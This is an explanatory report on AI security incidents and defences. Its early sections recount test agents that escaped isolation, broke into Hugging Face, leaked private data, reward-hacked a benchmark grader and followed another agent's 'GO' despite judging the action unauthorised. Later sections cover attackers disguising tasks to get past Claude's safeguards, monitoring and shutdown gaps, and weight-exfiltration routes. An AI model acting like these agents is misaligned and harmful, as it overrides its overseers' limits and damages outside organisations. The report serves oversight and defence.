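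The table also treats all leaks alike, whether the outsider builds harmless web pages or breaks into a bank. How long outsiders keep their access matters at least as much as how often they get it. A developer that cuts off intruders within an hour can safely take on many more partners than one that takes two weeks and has to hear about the intrusion from a journalist. Having fewer partners also means fewer organizations finding and repairing flaws.

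### Actions: OpenAI's test models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could build exploits, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards so that they wouldn't refuse the tasks, and it meant to keep them off the internet. The models got around the isolation without help from an outsider. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

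OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Many copies of the models were working at once as agents, each with its own task and tools. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), thousands of agents escaped and hundreds joined the attack.

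The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers.

Fortune (2026) wrote that the models had hacked the systems of four other services. OpenAI (2026) gave a narrower account in its updates to the first public statement, saying that the models had used credentials already exposed on the internet to enter one account at each of four services.

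The agents gained nothing from this effort. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among them. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. OpenAI calls the general pattern reward hacking, meaning that a model earns its score in a way its trainers didn't intend. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

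An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and the company announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

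OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The models were most dangerous inside the laboratory, where OpenAI had removed most of the protections that its customers' versions have.

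OpenAI found more cases as it searched its records. On 28 July it reported a small number of others. Kahn reported that by late September it had acknowledged dozens, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some cases, agents had put ChatGPT users' private images on the internet. OpenAI had written in August that the Hugging Face events did not affect customer data. That could still be true, but the statement could easily have reassured readers more than it should have.

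Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had got into real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Headlines in Constellation Research's *OpenAI* say that Claude hacked three companies and that AISI identified 19 instances in which Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks. AISI's figure counts attempts, so it shows how readily the models start an attack rather than how much damage they do.

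### Two pauses and the controls that followed

In late July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also separated its test systems more strictly from the internet and extended monitoring to all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the training and tests it covers.

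These measures failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot during an information-search test. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The agent did far less harm than the earlier agents did in July. The research firm Transluce reported that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented when Kahn wrote.

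In its second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models in research, for both training and testing, until it had closed the gap and attacked its own defences again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The company announced this only on 23 October, when it also disclosed a flaw in widely used software, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

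The main change was to train and test the models in an offline environment instead of one with a carefully filtered connection. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found further weaknesses, including new paths to the internet. Finding these in a planned test is much better than finding them in another incident. But the test can reveal only weaknesses that today's models can find, and the environment must also contain the stronger models that OpenAI trains in it.

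OpenAI also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that model output stops at most 35 seconds after a decision to halt it, and that output also stops if the system fails. This is much shorter than the two and a half hours in September, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to act. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors picked up suspicious activity, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent could therefore have run for about an hour even if everyone followed the rules. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI had shortened this delay by November for the most obvious danger, a model in training reaching the internet. The job now stops automatically, provided that the monitors detect the connection.

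During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company aims for a full safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but accepts that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for an AI model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research (where the July incident happened), staff use and release to customers.

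### How an escaped test could help an attacker

An expert told CBS News in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that "what happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside of them." No criminal was behind the intrusion, but that made little difference to Hugging Face, whose staff still had to contain the attack and reconstruct what the agents had done. Nobody can be sure of recalling data once it has been public. The measures developers use against malicious customers, such as vetting and account bans, could not have prevented the intrusion because no customer was involved.

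OpenAI also does not report that any attacker obtained a model. After the incident, it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. A similar incident could still help an attacker in several ways.

The simplest kind of leak is an agent posting something useful to attackers in public. In July, some agents put private test data where anyone could download it. If they had posted passwords or a working exploit, a criminal could have used these without access to an OpenAI model. The agents had also found several zero-days, which OpenAI says it reported to the software's makers.

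Agents can also weaken the developer's own defences. In July, agents reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI doesn't report that these credentials gave access to any weights, but an outsider who found such credentials, or followed the agents' path, would begin searching for the weights from inside the company's systems.

A third possibility is that an outsider gives the agents orders. OpenAI found that its agents did not always distrust goals from other agents. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised. An attacker able to write on such a board could perhaps have steered them in the same way. The attacker would then have had free use of a powerful model with reduced safeguards, and the developer would have had no account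 to ban. Nobody has reported such a case, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

An agent would do the most lasting damage by copying a model's weights to a computer outside the company. Copying weights would be harder than copying a dataset, because the weights of a large model take up far more space. But if an attacker then obtained the copy, OpenAI's 35-second stop would not help, because it works only on OpenAI's own machines.

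## Attacks and copying through the hosted service

Outsiders can get a lot from a closed model without stealing its weights. They can use the hosted service to attack someone until the developer notices and cuts them off. They can also collect the model's answers and train another model on them, and the developer can't take those answers back.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented attack is a September 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

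The group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools. A person picked the target. Copies of the model then mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in mainly to approve the start of an attack, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

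Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate probably leaves out much of what people did elsewhere, such as building the system that ran the model.

The model also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it is probably a smaller one now. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, which would have been very difficult if it had kept relying on invented passwords.

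The operators got Claude to help by disguising what the work was for, and Anthropic noticed them because their activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and affected organisations. It then improved the classifiers that detect hacking and began developing a system to detect it earlier.

Banning the group's accounts didn't undo the intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude.

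### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals and lone activists were working much as the state group had.

A Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer did. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A French-speaking activist working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties, media and think tanks.

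Most of these attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, but some also found new ones. One group, which probably worked from Changsha in China and included two undergraduates, had Claude search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software.

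All of them used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were available to the public. Attackers can therefore find some zero-days without a model like Mythos Preview. The NCSC said in November that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing exploited no new weaknesses, but some attackers may well be saving new ones for later.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in this period. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The public could use Fable 5 for only three days in June and then from 1 July, and Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects. The Discord group used Mythos Preview for two weeks, apparently without Anthropic noticing. Attackers who can get what they need from Opus also have little reason to struggle with Fable's stricter filters.

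### What account bans achieve

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and used what it learned to improve its detection. But banned users can open new accounts. In a case involving risky virus research, Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

Attackers can also use somebody else's account. A customer's software connects to the service with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. The activist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen keys. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner of a stolen key pays for the attacker's use, and the requests appear to come from the owner.

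There is now a market for such access. Thieves steal keys and logins, brokers sell them, and unauthorised resellers use each one until it stops working. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

Another criminal group broke into an AI vendor and then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Like the Discord group in April, it sought access through companies connected to Anthropic.

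When a break-in takes three hours and a stolen key works for three weeks, banning the attacker usually comes too late to protect the first victim, but it can still protect later ones.

### How distillation works

Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", is a common technique. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The current dispute is about companies that copy a competitor's model secretly and against its terms of use.

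In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood describes the process as opening fraudulent accounts, sending huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so laboratories there usually reach it through resellers known as "transfer stations". The resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards. Some laboratories also buy old conversations from resellers, who may have saved them without their customers' knowledge.

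The laboratory chooses questions that cover the skills it wants. It especially wants the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, because this shows the student model how to work through a problem. Developers hide or summarise this reasoning, though some laboratories have recovered it. The laboratory then cleans the collected material and removes poor examples. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, processed 770,609 exchanges this way in ten days in June.

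In training, the student receives a question *x* and adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answer *y* more likely. It does this by reducing the loss

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *y*ₜ is the answer's *t*-th token and *p* is the probability that the student gives to that token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is high when the teacher's next word surprises the student and falls towards zero as the student learns to predict it. Over many answers, the student also picks up habits that help with questions it has never seen. Some laboratories have the teacher grade the student's work as well.

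The student never receives the teacher's weights, and it can't learn from an answer that a filter blocked. It must also be capable enough to follow the teacher's reasoning, so the laboratory still needs a good starting model and enough chips to train it.

Training a student model on a teacher model's answers does not copy the teacher's safeguards. The student learns to refuse harmful requests only if the laboratory building it trains it to. Anthropic confirms that its protections against misuse are lost when another company distils Claude.

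Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distillation was a fragile basis for building models because developers were getting better at blocking it (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Better blocking would hurt the laboratory's next model but would not remove what a finished model has already learned.

### How much the laboratories collected

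The three largest American developers have all complained of such copying. Google published a tracker of distillation attempts this year. In February, OpenAI told the House that most attempts to distill its models came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

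Anthropic has published detailed figures. In February it accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more. Its September report gives these counts for 2026:

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
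| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

On average, DeepSeek used Claude more per day than Moonshot during the periods Anthropic counted, although Moonshot's total is almost twice as large. These averages assume that each company used Claude throughout its period.

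The table shows how heavily the companies used Claude, which is only a rough guide to how much their models learned from it, because not every exchange became training material. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work, and they saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. However, Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the table shows.

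The bans had limited effect here too. After Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of "industrial-scale" distillation. The agencies said that the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was central to how they developed their own models.

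The advisory lists the models that each company allegedly copied. Moonshot distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that MiniMax switched to collecting from a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data it got through distillation.

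The agencies cite groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and as many as millions of questions on a single topic. This is good evidence that somebody was collecting answers automatically, but weaker evidence of how much those answers contributed to any one model. For example, the advisory links DeepSeek's distillation to its V3 and R1 models, but all the Claude models that SecureWorld lists came out after the first versions of both, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

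The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5 is also uncertain. By 23 July, experts were already arguing over whether Moonshot had copied Fable 5. Because of the suspension in June, Moonshot had had less than four weeks of access by then, which is enough for the last stages of training but not for building a model from scratch. Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, says the customer requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude went overwhelmingly to Opus.

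The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. They did not say that the government directed the campaigns, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that it did.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Beijing's official reply did not address the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

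Some of the scepticism came from outside the Chinese government. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim about Kimi K3, and that some credited Moonshot's technical innovations. The next day, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse a standard research method with unauthorised copying, and to deal with the copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. Anthropic's September report partly addresses the complaint about evidence, though outsiders can't check its figures.

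### Does hacking ability pass to the student?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that does well on general tests, but it reached code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, compared with 20 for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of exploit building. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with these safeguards off, so they measured an ability that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

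Zhipu's experience supports this explanation. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect hacking answers from Fable. According to Anthropic, the filters degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

But simpler explanations could also account for Kimi K3's result. If Moonshot learned mainly from Opus models, those models may not have had the skill either. Opus 4.7 didn't escape the sandbox on any flaw when Lee and Brumley tested it, so even its unfiltered answers would have been a poor guide to the hardest steps.

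The result also fits AISI's estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview less than four months before the tests of Kimi K3. Moonshot may also have put little effort into training its model to build exploits.

Kimi K3 came closer to the American models in "The Last Ones", which it completed once in ten attempts. Taking over a weakly defended network depends more on general skills such as planning, coding and using tools, and Claude's ordinary answers contain many examples of these. The smaller gap could mean that filtering held back exploit building in particular, or that exploit building is simply harder to learn.

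Anthropic doubts that filtering is enough. It says a distilled model can help with dangerous work in hacking or biology even when the collected answers contain little about either, because it also learns the original model's general reasoning. The company makes this claim in one sentence, without figures, and has an interest in persuading governments that distillation is dangerous. But the claim is plausible, because someone who has learned to find and fix errors in code already has much of the skill needed to attack it.

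According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned at the end of September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability. If that is right, Zhipu reached that level without much help from Fable's hacking answers. It is hard to say how much distillation contributed, because Zhipu had also turned public records of known vulnerabilities into practice challenges, which a model can learn from by trial and error.

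A better test would be to train two copies of one model on the same teacher's answers, with the hacking material removed for one of them, and then compare the exploits they write. Kimi K3 can't settle the question because only Moonshot knows what it was trained on. For now, filtering most likely slows the spread of the hardest exploit skills but does much less to stop the spread of the general skills that help an attacker move through a network. Filtering by one developer also achieves little if a competitor offers an equally good teacher with weaker filters.

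Keeping a model off the public service gives stronger protection. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use.

### What the defences cost honest users

Fable's filters already block some harmless security and coding work. Anthropic has added other restrictions against distillation. Users now see a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training a student model but also makes it harder for programmers to see where Claude went wrong. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't change the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the model's reasoning. This blocks a common extraction technique, but it also hinders developers who edit long conversations for ordinary reasons.

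Anthropic can also require users who seem suspicious to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. This is a minor inconvenience for most people but a serious problem for anyone with a good reason to stay anonymous.

Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with monitoring. Some customers use services that store none of their conversations, and the platform in the virus research case used such a service to hide what its users were doing. Anthropic concluded that developers need to keep at least some data to detect misuse in advanced biology. If developers applied the same rule to hacking, a law firm or hospital that relies on nothing being stored would lose some privacy.

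Distillation also exposes people's data. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude from customers who thought they were using a Chinese model. The forwarded text included working passwords for a Russian government database.

The advisory's most contentious recommendation is to change answers in secret. In its notice, reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, CISA asks developers to detect suspicious activity, share intelligence with other companies and "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. They could give less detailed reasoning, for example, or reach the correct answer by a different route. Secrecy keeps distillers collecting the worse material instead of moving to other accounts, as Alibaba did, when they learn of a ban.

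But a developer can't always tell a distiller from a large company or a research group that sends many requests. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 distillers and 9,950 honest users, so more than two-thirds of the accounts receiving worse answers would belong to honest users. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest users, they would make up about 18% of the flagged accounts.

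These rates are illustrative, but real distillers are probably also a small minority, so even a good detector could affect many honest customers. The agencies say developers should tell legitimate researchers about such changes, but an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get no notice and so would have no reason to complain. Without complaints, the developer would struggle to learn how often its detector is wrong.

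## State espionage against model weights

Copying Claude's weights gives a thief more than distillation would, because the thief has the whole model, including the hacking skills that filters keep out of the outputs a distiller collects.

Spy agencies have an obvious interest in stealing model weights. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. His remarks show that the head of a large spy service has noticed what the models can do. However, he was describing a danger to China, and his remarks are not evidence that his ministry has tried to steal either model.

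### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). The rating applies to each company as a whole, not to its individual models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). A company could therefore guard its most dangerous model better than its rating suggests.

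Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered requests for comment.

Anthropic's objection is fair about the exact rating, since outside reviewers can miss protections that a company keeps secret, though they can also miss weaknesses. But it barely weakens the main finding, because Anthropic had already written in August that its security was not designed to stop the most capable state attackers.

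The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Apart from the two anonymous sources and Rosen, it consists of a break-in in July 2026, when the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts. Hacktron did this with far fewer resources than a spy agency has. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) takes the break-in as a sign that a state could easily steal the company's secrets. That goes too far, because an employee's account may not give access to the weights.

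### RAND's five levels

The scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sets out what a developer would need to do to protect its weights from different kinds of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and looked for evidence that attackers had used each attack method in the real world.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. Each class can do everything that the weaker ones can. RAND defines a security level for each class, and each level builds on the ones below it. SL3, for example, is the protection needed against the third class.

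| Level | Attackers it should keep out | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and secure logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept on servers and off staff laptops, with better encryption and monitoring |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it |
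| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | Weights that stay encrypted even while chips are using them, and much stricter isolation of the systems that hold them |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Almost complete isolation, with most communication disabled in the hardware, and defences against tampered equipment and leaking signals |

The gaps between the upper levels are large. RAND's third class of attacker is roughly ten professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The fourth is about a hundred people with a year, $10 million, a state's legal cover and access to communications networks. The fifth is about a thousand experts who may spend years and up to $1 billion on a single target. A company that has just reached SL3 is therefore far from SL4, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it makes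 little practical difference.

The framework's upper levels are also its least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed about what the three weaker classes could do but disagreed much more about states. One of their sharpest disagreements was over who has ready access to large numbers of zero-days.

That disagreement matters more now than it did in 2024. A criminal group with a model like Mythos Preview could find many zero-days, which used to take a large team. The protections that RAND chose for SL3 may therefore no longer stop the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially over time.

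### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways in which an attacker could get closer to the weights, and groups them into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What the defender has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Fix known flaws quickly and limit the damage that unknown ones can do |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Make sure that a stolen password is not enough |
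| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Check the products that decide who gets in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Find wrong settings, forgotten copies and weaker side entrances |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Secure the AI software and watch for attempts to copy a model through its answers |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Guard isolated networks, cables and the signals that equipment gives off |
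| Physical access | 7 | Protect buildings and hardware, against threats from smuggled devices up to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Vet suppliers, their equipment and the outside code in the company's products |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Protect staff from bribes and extortion, and screen job applicants |

A developer has to cover all nine categories of attack, because even excellent network security won't stop a bribed technician. Many of the methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, and a defence that ignores these eight can't get beyond SL3.

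The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for the chance that a single operation using it would succeed. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic protections, so the scores probably overstate the danger to OpenAI or Anthropic from any one attempt. But a state can try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65%.

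States can also afford repeated attempts because they have already paid for the tools. RAND points out that a spy agency reuses the same tools and infrastructure against many targets, so one more attack costs it much less than an outsider might estimate by adding up the cost of developing every part from scratch.

### What Anthropic wrote in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, with an appendix on the security of model weights. The report covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on ai.rud.is.

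Anthropic protects its strongest models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it introduced with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales, despite their similar names. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights from criminals, activists and corporate spies. The August report excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine several new zero-days in one attack. Anthropic added that no leading developer, itself included, could stop such attackers yet, and that it was investing heavily in becoming able to.

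ai.rud.is lists ten controls from the appendix. Several make a stolen account less useful. Two people must approve access to the weights, for instance, staff log in with physical security keys, and the most powerful cloud accounts have to prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic also allows only approved programs and devices, restricts where in cloud storage the weights may be, divides its network into separate parts, and rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. The remaining two controls are central monitoring for unusual activity and a limit on how fast data can leave.

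These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't judge how well they work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten and removed them from the public version without saying which six had them. That decision is easy to defend, because publishing the gaps would help attackers. As a result, the list shows which measures Anthropic has installed, but not how much of the company they cover.

Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from several suppliers, some with weaker security than others, and each new site is another place to attack. AI models are also increasing attackers' abilities faster than defences are improving. Finally, as Anthropic blocks distillation and checks its customers more strictly, theft becomes the more attractive way to get a model without safeguards.

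Theft may also be the only way for an outsider to get a model that its developer never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August document describes a more capable model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Keeping such a model inside the company rules out misuse by customers, but the weights remain on the company's servers and are worth more to a spy than those of any released model.

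### A limit on outgoing data

The size of a large model's weights is one of the few advantages a defender has. A spy can photograph a document or memorise a password, but has to move an enormous file to steal a model. If the developer limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, copying them out takes longer.

The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, would be 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes, if the developer stored each parameter in 4 bits. The time needed to send the file out is its size in bits divided by the transfer rate in bits per second.

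| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 1.4 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 13 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 130 days |

A thief could copy the weights overnight at 1 gigabit per second, but would have to stay undetected for more than four months at 1 megabit per second. By then the model would be out of date. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI gives, the newest models could handle tasks nearly twice as long as the stolen model could.

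A commercial model has to send out data all day, and a thief could hide the weights in that traffic. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second is enough for roughly 31,000 tokens a second, but a popular service needs far more. If it sent 10 million tokens a second, or 320 megabits per second, a thief who hid the weights in just 1% of that traffic would have all of them in about 40 days. The developer can make this harder by keeping the machines that hold the weights behind a narrow connection that carries only answers, and by checking that the volume of data matches the number of answers.

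The limit also has to apply to all copies together. If a developer runs the model at 100 sites and limits each to 1 megabit per second, the total limit is 100 megabits per second, and a thief with access to every site could collect the file in 31 hours. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service, so its total limit depends partly on those companies.

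A limit on the network connection doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out of the building on a portable drive, since one the size of a phone can hold 1.4 terabytes. It also doesn't stop an attacker who leaves the weights where they are and secretly uses the model inside the company, as the Discord group did on a small scale through a contractor.

A data limit protects small files least. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-megabyte collection of documents can be copied out in 80 seconds. RAND notes that a model's design is much harder to protect than its weights, both for this reason and because many more employees need to know it. The limit is therefore useful mainly for protecting the weights, and even then it only delays theft. A patient spy agency can wait 130 days if nobody is watching the connection.

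### What a thief needs to run the model

According to RAND, someone who has a model's weights also needs computing power to use them, along with the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into). The architecture is the smaller problem, because a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

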